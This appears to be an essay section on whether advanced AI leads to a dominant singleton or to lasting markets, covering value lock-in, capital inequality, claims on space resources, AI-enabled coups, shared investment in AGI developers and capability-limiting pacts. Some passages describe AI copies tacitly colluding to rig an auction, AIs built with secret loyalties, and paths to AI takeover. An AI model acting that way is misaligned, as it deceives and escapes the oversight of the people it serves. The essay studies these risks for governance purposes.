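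People may also agree on the wrong things. They might pay for harsh punishments, or leave most of space empty as a nature reserve. They might cooperate only with people like themselves. Someone might value her nation's good a hundred times as much as everyone's. She would then rather join a billion fellow citizens than 10 billion people from around the world, because a tenth as many people would contribute but she would value the result a hundred times as much.

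Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor suggest one reason why even a lone ruler might fund a shared good. The universe may contain vast numbers of agents who reason as she does but want different things for themselves. If she takes her own choice as evidence of theirs, then deciding to fund something they all value suggests that they will fund it too. She wouldn't need to communicate with them, and she couldn't benefit from their contributions while keeping her own money, because keeping it would be evidence that they had kept theirs. The argument works only if she accepts a disputed theory of how to make decisions, and if she and those agents value some of the same things.

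## Which outcomes would become permanent?

A bad division of power or wealth does much less harm if people can correct it later. In the past, rulers died, rivals conquered empires and heirs squandered fortunes, so even very harmful arrangements eventually ended. Advanced AI could remove several of these causes of change. Both singletons and markets might then produce lock-in, a situation that is practically impossible to reverse.

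### Values that never drift

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, would let an institution pursue the same values for millions of years.

The institution would first need a lasting specification of its values. Constitutions keep their wording for centuries, but each generation of judges interprets them differently. An institution with AGI could also store minds that understood the founders' intentions, and consult them about cases the founders never foresaw.

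The institution would then need staff who kept to the specification. Human organisations drift partly because they have to replace everyone every few decades with people who have their own aims. An AI official would never have to retire, and the institution could run exact copies of it wherever it needed more officials. This assumes that developers can give an AI chosen values, which they can't yet do reliably.

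Stored values might still decay as hardware fails, but error correction can make this extremely slow. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, and the institution compares 11 copies every year and restores whatever most of them agree on. A bit is lost only if at least six of its copies flip in the same year. A specification of a billion bits would have about one lasting error every two million years. With 21 copies, the average time between lasting errors rises to about three billion billion years.

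The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If they all had the same flaw from the start, or the same clever argument misled them all, comparing them would not expose the error. Learning something new might also change an AI's goals if they depend on everything else it knows, so copying alone would not be enough to preserve them. The institution would have to test each updated AI against older versions, or forbid some kinds of learning and accept being less capable. It could accept that only if it had no serious rivals.

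### Who could overthrow it?

The argument therefore also requires a dominant institution, one whose military and economic power nobody can contest. Even a small risk of defeat would be too much. An institution with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being overthrown each year has only an even chance of lasting about 700 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

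Goldstein and Salib think the likelihood of lock-in depends mainly on whether a dominant institution emerges, which they see as a question about institutions rather than technology. Elections, separated powers and individual rights help to stop anyone from becoming dominant, so Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path to such an institution if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to set one up. Goldstein and Salib reply that people in democracies are promised that nobody will consolidate power permanently, so it is unclear why they would accept this. Groups with different values could commit to a bargain by building AIs whose goals reflected it, but they could also use contracts or legislation, which bind them less tightly.

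One reason to prefer the AIs is that groups may fear one another more than their own mistakes. A minority that expects to lose every vote 50 years from now gains little from a law that the future majority can repeal. It might accept a bargain that nobody could ever improve if that also meant nobody could ever break it.

Goldstein and Salib are right that faithful copying doesn't lock in an institution's rule if rivals can still defeat it. Their observation that no institution has ever been safe from rivals is weaker evidence, because no past ruler could copy his most loyal officials. Their argument works only where elections and courts still restrain whoever controls the AGI. A developer with a decisive lead, or a government that had taken it over, wouldn't need anyone's consent.

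Obedient AI soldiers could also make it impossible for citizens to resist a government that ignored an election. Goldstein and Salib respond that the AIs may have their own goals and come into conflict with the leaders they serve. That is possible, but only if the leaders had failed to give the AIs lasting loyalty. The institutional argument therefore can't entirely replace the technical one.

### When a singleton goes bad

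A singleton's failures could last even if it never deliberately fixed its values. It would lack the outside pressures that help correct a bad state: rivals, emigration and the example of better-run neighbours. East Germany faced all three. Millions of people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many who stayed could watch West German television. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control might also let a bad singleton prevent internal challenges forever.

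Losing these pressures matters more than concentrating the risk in one state. Suppose each of many states has a 0.2 per cent chance of going bad every year, and each bad state has a 2 per cent chance of recovering. In the long run, about 9 per cent of them will be bad at any time. A singleton that was just as likely to go bad but could never recover would have an 86 per cent chance of being bad after 1,000 years. To reduce that chance to 9 per cent, it would have to be about 20 times less likely to go bad each year, or more than 200 times less likely over 10,000 years.

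Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. One region might plan its economy while another left it to markets. People could see how other regions fared and move to the one they preferred, much as they do between countries, and a failed policy need not ruin everyone.

This would protect people much better from mistakes in one region than from mistakes by the central agency. If the regions could defeat the agency together, it would no longer be a singleton. If they couldn't, and its values changed, it could close their borders or make them all adopt the same system. Bostrom notes that internal diversity could help a singleton achieve its goals, so a superintelligent one might also keep its regions different for selfish reasons. But that reason would last only while it could still learn from them.

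### Owners who stay rich

Markets might make the division of wealth permanent even if no institution dominated the world. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker can use only so many tools, so as the rich accumulated capital such as tools and factories, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. Owners of capital in developed countries have usually received only 20 to 40 per cent of national income. But if robots can do the workers' jobs, accumulating more capital won't raise wages, and almost all income will eventually go to owners.

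A person who owned nothing would then have no wages to save, and even people who owned something could fall far behind. Suppose two families both earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth. One reinvests nine-tenths of what it earns and the other reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 9 and 5 per cent a year. If they start with equal wealth, the first family will be about 42 times as rich as the second after a century.

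People would also start with unequal wealth. The wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. Talent would help newcomers less than it does now. Blue Origin had much more money than SpaceX for most of its history, but SpaceX has far outperformed it, partly because exceptional engineers are hard to find and hire, even with a lot of money. If AIs were the best engineers, anyone with enough chips could run as many as they liked.

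Family fortunes have often ended because an heir spent them. Trammell and Patel expect owners to prevent this with trusts that limit what heirs can spend, and perhaps with AIs that hold heirs to a plan. Some owners might never die. In the extreme case, Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to control all the galaxies.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) objects that workers' share of income would fall to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. Capital can do so only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward its owner for saving. If better models make AI hardware lose 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want another 3 per cent, the return must stay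 above 33 per cent however many machines there are. A shortage of land alone could push the return below that level. Capital's share of income might then stop rising at 70 or 80 per cent.

This is a good objection to the most extreme forecast, and some people might still build wealth from nothing by saving. But it doesn't show that large fortunes would shrink. Once the total stock of capital stopped growing, an owner who spent exactly what her capital earned would keep the same share of the total indefinitely.

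A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that AIs will end up owning the capital and the human share will fall to almost nothing. Fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and AIs would probably understand their value first. In that case today's rich families wouldn't inherit the galaxies, but most people would be no better off.

Governments could break up fortunes with taxes, and Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital. They acknowledge that robot factories could move almost anywhere, so countries would have to coordinate. Economic Forces replies that savers could escape even a worldwide tax by saving less. If they insist on a return of 3 per cent a year after tax and the government takes half, they won't pay for machines that yield less than 6 per cent. Workers would then have fewer machines and lower wages. The objection is serious while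 most people live on wages, but much less so if wages have almost disappeared.

A tax on land and other natural resources avoids the problem, since nobody can move land or produce less of it. Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income today, but Trammell and Patel presume that their share would approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world. The tax could then redistribute nearly everything, if a government were still strong enough to collect it. A singleton could collect it easily, because owners would have nowhere else to hold their property. A well-meaning singleton might therefore be better than competing states at keeping private fortunes from becoming permanent.

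### First claims on the stars

Natural resources matter even more in space, where almost nobody owns anything yet. MacAskill (2025) warns in *How to make the future better* that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by seizing resources in the solar system. Those resources could supply perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so whoever took them could outgrow everyone else without a war.

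A finite supply of resources makes the lead permanent. Suppose two powers each double their holdings every month, and one starts three months before the other. The first is always eight times as large, so it holds eight-ninths of everything once nothing is left to claim. The second can expect to reach the first's current size three months later only while both are still growing.

Owners could also keep their claims to distant star systems without dominating anyone else. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* says that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle hold them forever. Even if owners later traded or gave away some systems, the final distribution would depend heavily on the first. This weakens Goldstein and Salib's reply to the lock-in argument, because thousands of institutions might each be impossible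 to overthrow in its own territory, and elections on Earth would do little to change that.

Goldstein and Salib use the history of American industry to answer the worry that first claims to resources would become permanent. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib argue that trade moves resources to whoever can make the best use of them, regardless of who had them first. An owner who holds out for a better price gives others a reason to invent substitutes, and may be left with something nobody wants.

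Companies rarely stay dominant, but their owners can keep their wealth after that dominance ends. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, Rockefeller kept his stake in the separate companies and became richer as their shares rose. His fortune later passed to charities and many heirs, and Carnegie gave most of his away, but an owner who never died might keep a fortune indefinitely.

Trade also changes who uses a resource more readily than it changes who is rich. If someone claims 1,000 star systems and sells 900 at their full value, she has fewer stars but is just as rich. People who own nothing and whose work is worth nothing can't buy the stars. They could still get rich by inventing a better way to use the stars, because, as Goldstein and Salib rightly point out, owning a resource doesn't give anyone a monopoly on ideas about it. But if AIs do the inventing, it will require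 computing power, and the owners of resources will have most of that.

Substitutes are a good check on the owner of one particular resource. Drivers can switch from petrol to electricity, and if stars have many owners, a buyer can go to another one. But nothing can replace energy and matter in general, and a technology that got more out of each star would make stars more valuable. The argument from trade and substitutes is therefore fairly strong while people can still discover new resources, but much weaker once everything has a permanent owner.

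Permanent ownership would still leave more room for change than permanent values. An owner who held a galaxy forever might change her mind about what to do with it, or listen to someone with a better idea, while an institution built to obey a fixed specification could do neither.

It is also uncertain how much of this people will settle soon. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates, as a personal judgement, that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That would shrink the typical distance of possible outcomes from the average by only about 18 per cent, leaving most of the uncertainty to later generations.

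### Leaving one order for another

People who are unsure what kind of future is best have a reason to prefer arrangements they can undo. Some supporters of a singleton argue that it has this advantage, because it could dissolve itself if it turned out to be a mistake, whereas nobody could recall colonists who had already left for distant stars. Others argue that competition can turn into a singleton but not the other way round, because a singleton is stable by definition.

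The two claims are compatible because a singleton that nobody can overthrow could still choose to give up power. A world republic might vote to break itself up. A dictator, or an AI whose goals required it to stay in control, probably wouldn't, even though these are the singletons people would most want dissolved.

The claim that competition tends towards a singleton has some support in history. Bostrom describes a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances. Large empires have broken up many times, but they had outside rivals, so those breakups are weak evidence about whether a singleton would last.

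Even rare changes matter over very long periods. If a world of competing powers had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a singleton in any century, and singletons never dissolved, the chance of a singleton after 10,000 years would be 63 per cent. If singletons also had a 1 per cent chance of dissolving each century, civilisation would spend about half its time under each order in the long run. Anyone who claims that competition always ends in a singleton therefore needs evidence both that singletons form and that they almost never dissolve.

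While everyone lives on or near Earth, competing powers can still merge or conquer one another. Once colonists are too far away for any later force to reach, competition could no longer produce a single order for everyone, although each isolated colony could become a singleton in its own region.

Dissolving a singleton might not restore what came before it. If the singleton had owned everything, somebody would have to decide who got what, and the new owners might keep their shares for as long as first claimants would. The singleton might also have to guard against one of its successors seizing control of the rest. To leave a working market behind, it would have to create separate owners and courts before it gave up the power to protect them.

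## Ways to keep markets before and after one agent dominates

Most proposals for protecting markets would have to take effect before one agent dominates, because separate owners and independent courts are easier to keep than to rebuild. Until then, governments, courts and rival companies can enforce rules against a developer that grows too strong. Afterwards, only the dominant agent could enforce rules, including any that restrained it.

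### Breaking up a company that sells nothing

Goldstein and Salib expect democracies to break up firms that gain too much market power, as the United States did with Standard Oil. That case took about five years, from the government's lawsuit in 1906 to the Supreme Court's ruling in 1911. If an AI developer's models doubled in capability every four months, they would be about 33,000 times as capable by the end of a case that long, and the developer might no longer have to obey the court.

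Regulators would also have to look at more than sales. Early in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that used its tools to build better tools. It might sell a few minor patents, but it kept its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries at once. Hanson doubted that such a plan could work. But if an AI developer tried it, regulators who measured only market shares would notice nothing until the developer entered those industries. To act sooner, they would have to track the developer's computing power, test its internal models, and have the right to intervene before any customer was harmed.

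In one respect, an AI developer would be easier to break up than an oil company, because a court could order it to give its rivals copies of its best model. They would then have equally good models overnight. But a developer with 80 per cent of the chips could still run four times as many copies as all its rivals together, so the court would also have to divide the chips, which can't be copied.

Governments could also try to make a runaway lead less likely. According to Hanson, the best competitor's lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once helps a company to win again. It tends to be smaller when competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. A government could promote shared standards without taking companies to court. But Hanson acknowledged that anyone who cares mainly about how good the winner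 is should want more variation between competitors.

Yudkowsky thought the value of sharing discoveries depended on the technology. Where progress is smooth, nobody can dominate even if nobody shares. Where it is steeper, a developer that keeps its discoveries private can pull away, and sharing prevents this. But some technologies may have cliffs, where one more discovery lets its owner take over, however much everyone had shared until then. He expected AI to have such cliffs. The short leads among today's developers suggest that nobody has reached one yet, but there could still be one ahead.

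### Ten bidders with one mind

Wide access to AI would give more people a stake in keeping markets open. Goldstein and Salib think democracy might work very differently depending on who owns the AIs. A government might own a single dominant system, or a handful of companies might compete fiercely. Many people might own AIs because cheap models are nearly as good as the best, or billions of AIs might own themselves.

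Cheap models that people can own protect competition better than cheap subscriptions. A bakery that rents its AI from a large company could lose access to it if that company decided to open bakeries. The bakery would avoid this problem by running a model on its own computers.

Counting competitors would be harder if AIs traded for themselves. Suppose ten mining companies bid for the same site, and a copy of the same AI runs each one. If the copies share a goal, they could rig the auction without exchanging messages, because each can work out what the others will do. An authority that counted companies would find ten bidders, even though they were acting as one.

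Goldstein and Salib divide the legal problem according to whose goals the AIs pursue. If an AI only carries out its owner's wishes, the law can change the AI's behaviour by punishing the owner. AIs with their own goals would need legal rights and duties, and the law would have to decide which AIs count as the same person. Otherwise an AI could borrow money, copy itself, and leave the original with the debt.

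They would also put many of the rules about AI voters into the constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them. They suggest that AIs should vary randomly in ideology when they reproduce. Similar variation in other goals might also make the ten identical bidders differ from one another. Another suggestion is that every new AI should start with basic liberal values. This seems riskier, because whoever decided what counted as a liberal value could influence every later election and many purchases.

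### A coup needs fewer people

Someone who controlled powerful AIs might seize the state instead of competing for customers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have traditionally needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse or warn somebody. If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, the plot has a 12 per cent chance of staying secret. If AIs replace all but three of the plotters, the chance rises to 73 per cent.

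Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AIs that are openly loyal to one leader, AIs built with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the strongest systems. They want AIs to refuse to help with coups, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the best models. Goldstein and Salib also support guarding against AI-enabled coups, as one of several liberal measures.

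Audits matter more for AIs than for human soldiers because copies share their faults. If one AI soldier has a hidden loyalty, a million copies of it could change sides at once. Auditors can miss things, so giving legislatures and courts strong AIs of their own is a useful second defence. Both measures have to be in place before a coup, because afterwards an auditor who finds a hidden loyalty will have nobody to report it to.

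### Selling shares in the winner

The state can also do the seizing. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes to make this harder by letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the leading developers. A developer would still have to obey its host country's laws, but the host government would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares. Bostrom calls this basically the status quo and says he isn't highly confident in it, but wanted people to be able to compare it with other plans.

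The host country's courts would have to enforce these promises against their own government, which might ignore them in an emergency. Bostrom therefore adds protections that don't rely on the courts. Politicians and business leaders who owned shares would lose money if the government seized the company. The company could also keep some of its data centres abroad. Foreign countries could hold digital keys to the data centres at home, so that these would run only while enough countries kept sending signed messages.

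Letting fewer countries stop the computers protects better against seizure but increases exposure to blackmail. Suppose nine countries hold keys, and the host has a 20 per cent chance of winning over each of them. If stopping the computers takes six countries, the host needs four on its side and has about a 9 per cent chance of getting them. If it takes three, the host needs seven, and its chance falls to 0.03 per cent. But any three countries could then also shut the company down for selfish reasons. If each had a 10 per cent chance of wanting to, the chance of a shutdown would be 5 per cent, compared with 0.006 per cent if six were needed.

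Selling shares widely doesn't necessarily spread control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If the public bought 900 million one-vote shares and the founders kept 1 million 1,000-vote shares, the founders would have 53 per cent of the votes but receive only about 0.1 per cent of the profits. Bostrom would ideally spread both votes and profits widely.

He argues that even unequal share ownership would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for shares worldwide. A project that all Americans owned equally would score 0.96, because it would leave out 95.8 per cent of humanity. The gap is small and the figure for shares is a rough estimate, but the comparison undercuts the assumption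 that public ownership must be more equal.

The plan protects owners better than it protects competition. An investor who owns 1 per cent of each of five developers has less reason to care which of them wins, so she has less reason to support sabotage or war, but she also gains little if one of them undercuts the others. This could matter because three asset managers already control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. One version of the plan would end competition between developers, because the government would hinder the chosen company's rivals and waive antitrust law so that the company could buy them. Bostrom takes no position on whether one developer would be better than several.

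Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further and recommends a joint project with a monopoly on developing AGI. The project's members would have to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The paper's model for the project is Intelsat, a consortium of countries that built a satellite network and voted roughly in proportion to what each had invested. The project could still sell its AI to companies that compete with one another. But as Bostrom points out, the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival to Intelsat, so the members would also need a way to prevent competing projects.

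Some people think shares will be worthless anyway. The essay *on owning galaxies* mocks the idea that people will exchange AI stocks for galaxies, because that would require property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligence. A commenter replied that property rights might survive if AIs keep following a written specification in the spirit their developers intended. The safety of shares would then depend on the specification. Bostrom means his plan mainly for the period before full superintelligence, when courts can still protect a shareholder. He hopes it would reduce conflict during that period and leave influence more widely spread at its end.

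### A pact to slow down

AI developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. They might temporarily limit how capable their models can become and let outside evaluators work inside each company to check that everyone keeps to the limit.

Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, but a pact to pause AI progress could protect competition. Suppose the leading company is four months ahead of its rival, and both agree that nobody will train a better model than the leader's for six months. The rival catches up after four months, and customers can then choose between two equally good models. The companies can still compete on price.

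A pact that caps capability and lets anyone catch up is much better for competition than one that fixes everyone's place. If the leader and a rival four months behind both agree to work at half speed, the leader stays just as far ahead in capability, and the rival needs eight months to reach the leader's current position. If a pact's members can decide who else may build AI, or how many customers each of them gets, they have formed a cartel.

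Competition also makes the pact necessary. Bostrom notes that a leading developer might want to pause while it tests safeguards, but is less able to when less careful rivals are close behind. Each rival has the same problem. A shared limit solves it if everyone can check that the others comply.

Yudkowsky's cliffs make compliance harder to check. He pointed out that a developer could leave a sharing agreement and do private research while still watching everyone else's open progress. Suppose a pact limits its members to one doubling of capability every eight months, and one member secretly doubles every month. It would be about six times as capable as the others after three months, and about 1,400 times after a year. Annual inspections would come too late, which is a good reason to have evaluators work inside the companies all the time. Evaluators can only report what they find, so a government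 would have to punish the cheat, and other governments would have to put pressure on any government that refused.

A slowdown can also last too long. Goldstein and Salib object to the "long reflection", a proposed period for working out what a good future is before society does anything irreversible. They think a reflection lasting centuries would have to block even modest economic growth, and ask whether it would require a ban on developing AI. Their objection applies only weakly to a pause of a few months, but more strongly to a pact with no end date. An authority that could stop every unauthorised AI project on Earth would also have much of the power of a singleton.

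Bostrom suggests that a singleton created before anyone has a decisive lead could distribute the benefits more equally than one created by whoever gets the lead. The people designing it could still bargain, since none of them could yet impose terms on the rest. This might be a reason to design a singleton deliberately.

### One guard instead of ten

Yudkowsky's "Singletons Rule OK", his reply to Hanson during the 2008 debate, argues for a single enforcer partly on the basis of defence costs. Suppose ten powers each produce 100 a year and spend 30 of it guarding against the others, which leaves 700 between them. If a single guard could protect them all for 5 each, they would have 950. They would be better off even if the guard charged 29 each, but once they had disarmed, it could charge 60. The savings are therefore a good reason to want a guard only if it can't raise its own fee.

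Yudkowsky also wanted an enforcer that did more than protect property. He argued that a future can't successfully ban slavery unless something can stop people from using their computing power in certain ways. He imagined somebody keeping a vast number of captive minds in a computer around a distant star and defending the computer against all rescuers. A market wouldn't free the captives, because they would own nothing.

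Neighbours might be able to free captive minds without forming a singleton, by threatening the slave owner. But they would first have to know about the captives, and a computer full of suffering minds may look like any other from outside, so somebody would need the right to inspect it. An inspector who can enter every computer can also read every trade secret and shut down any business, so an enforcer that can prevent the worst abuses will usually also be able to override the market.

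Hanson replied that he was wary of "the sort of total war that might be required to create a singleton". In the example, each power has 70 left without the guard. If a war to install the guard permanently destroyed more than a quarter of what they all produce, each would end up with less than 70, even ignoring the deaths. An enforcer that everyone would welcome may therefore not be worth fighting for.

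Hanson also thought that people could start such a war by expecting it, because a total war exists whenever any substantial group believes it does. A project that announces its AI will take over the world sounds like it is declaring war on everyone else. If its AI couldn't take over easily, the project would have provoked a serious conflict for nothing. He compared this to a man who shows that he means to squash an ant and badly underestimates what the ant can do in return.

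Yudkowsky objected that he hadn't attacked anybody, and that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson had already said that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if Yudkowsky's assumptions about AI were correct. So they disagreed mainly about how likely it was that somebody could soon impose a guard, and less about whether one would be useful. That makes Hanson's warning hard to dismiss, because a group that wrongly believed it was in a race to rule the world could do a lot of damage.

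### Why it might choose markets

Bostrom describes a superintelligent singleton that people living under it would hardly notice from day to day. It would guarantee security, or perform a few other minimal tasks of government, while people pursued their own goals. He warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid or prone to micromanaging, like a large human bureaucracy. But if a singleton could plan nimbly, the clumsiness of human central planning would not give it a reason to choose markets.

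The singleton might choose markets to learn what people want, since people reveal a good deal when they spend their own money. This reason would weaken as the singleton got better at predicting what they want. It might also want people to discover things it would miss. But Bostrom suggests that it could keep itself diverse with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of something and build on the ones that work best. The singleton would need a market for discovery only while independent people kept finding things that its own experiments didn't.

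Distance is a more durable reason to decentralise. A settlement ten light years away would wait 20 years for an answer to a question. By then, an economy that doubled every year would be about a million times as large. Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilisation spread over such distances with many levels of government. Levels that cover wider areas would have looser rules, and the widest might require little more than peace.

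As with Hayek's scattered knowledge, though, copies of the singleton could make the local decisions without a market. Distance would give the singleton the strongest reason to keep markets if it didn't trust those copies. A copy that only enforced contracts would have fewer excuses to build up power than one that ran every factory, and visiting traders could report on it to the singleton.

Of these reasons to keep markets, only respect for autonomy would still hold if the singleton could do anything. Suppose a woman wants to open a restaurant, and the singleton knows the restaurant will fail. If it cares only about what it judges to be her welfare, it has a reason to stop her. If it values people running their own lives, it will let her try, however accurate its forecast, and it will also want her to have some money to try with. A singleton of this kind might therefore divide wealth fairly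 and then leave people to trade, as in the second welfare theorem.

### A referee that can also play

A dominant agent passes the formality test if a sale would still stand when the agent dislikes its result. Bostrom's unnoticed singleton doesn't pass just because it usually leaves people alone. Suppose it lets a million sales go through, and then somebody buys a chip factory that might one day help to build a rival. The singleton would cancel that sale, because protecting its own security is part of its job.

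Sales of bread would probably be safe from this kind of interference. Sales of computer chips, power stations and rockets would need the singleton's permission, and these assets may be most of what is worth owning. If the singleton alone decides what counts as a threat, it can widen the definition whenever it likes. A market that depends on its permission is therefore at least partly a formality, and might become entirely one.

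A singleton that had verifiably bound itself to respect sales would do much better. If it had several parts, they could bind one another without any outside power. It might give its citizens, courts and regions keys like those Bostrom suggests for data centres, so that its police robots would stop working if enough key holders objected. The singleton as a whole would still be supreme, but no single office could cancel a sale. The key holders would have to be hard to deceive, bribe or replace, which would be very difficult to ensure when they were dealing with a superintelligence.

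A singleton with only one mind has no separate part that could hold a key. The people living under it would have to verify that it would keep to the rule even when the result went strongly against its goals, and that it would continue to do so after it had learned much more. Nobody can yet verify that about an AI. If somebody could, the singleton's market would pass the test, even though the singleton could quickly abolish it.

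Unbreakable rules may also be impossible to fix. A singleton bound to enforce every contract would have to enforce one that sold a mind into slavery. Yudkowsky's idea of letting an 80 per cent majority control the master account would allow such a mistake to be corrected, but it would also let 80 per cent of the population rob the rest.

A singleton could end competition even if it respected everyone's property rights. Suppose it owns 99 per cent of all resources. It could outbid anyone for a mine, or sell copper below cost for a thousand years to drive its competitors out of business. To preserve competition, it would have to promise to stay out of most markets as well as not to steal.

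Several conditions can keep market competition going, and some of them can outlast the arrival of a dominant agent:

| Condition | How it keeps competition going | Can it hold after dominance? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable power | No owner can take what the others have or dictate their terms | Not between the dominant agent and everyone else, but it can hold among the other owners if the agent stops any of them from overpowering the rest |
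| Rapid diffusion | Rivals copy a new idea before its inventor can pull far ahead | Among the other owners, yes; the dominant agent can keep its own discoveries secret |
| Costly seizure | A ruler gains more by taxing owners than by robbing them | For a while, but the cost falls as the agent learns to run what it takes and replace anyone who resists |
| Gains from trade | Each side has something that the other can get more cheaply by buying it | Yes, where the agent wants willing effort or knowledge that people can hide, though this doesn't protect land or mines |
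| An enforcer bound by its rules | Sales stand even when the enforcer dislikes them | Yes, if its values or its divided powers reliably hold it to the rules, and if it also stays out of most markets |
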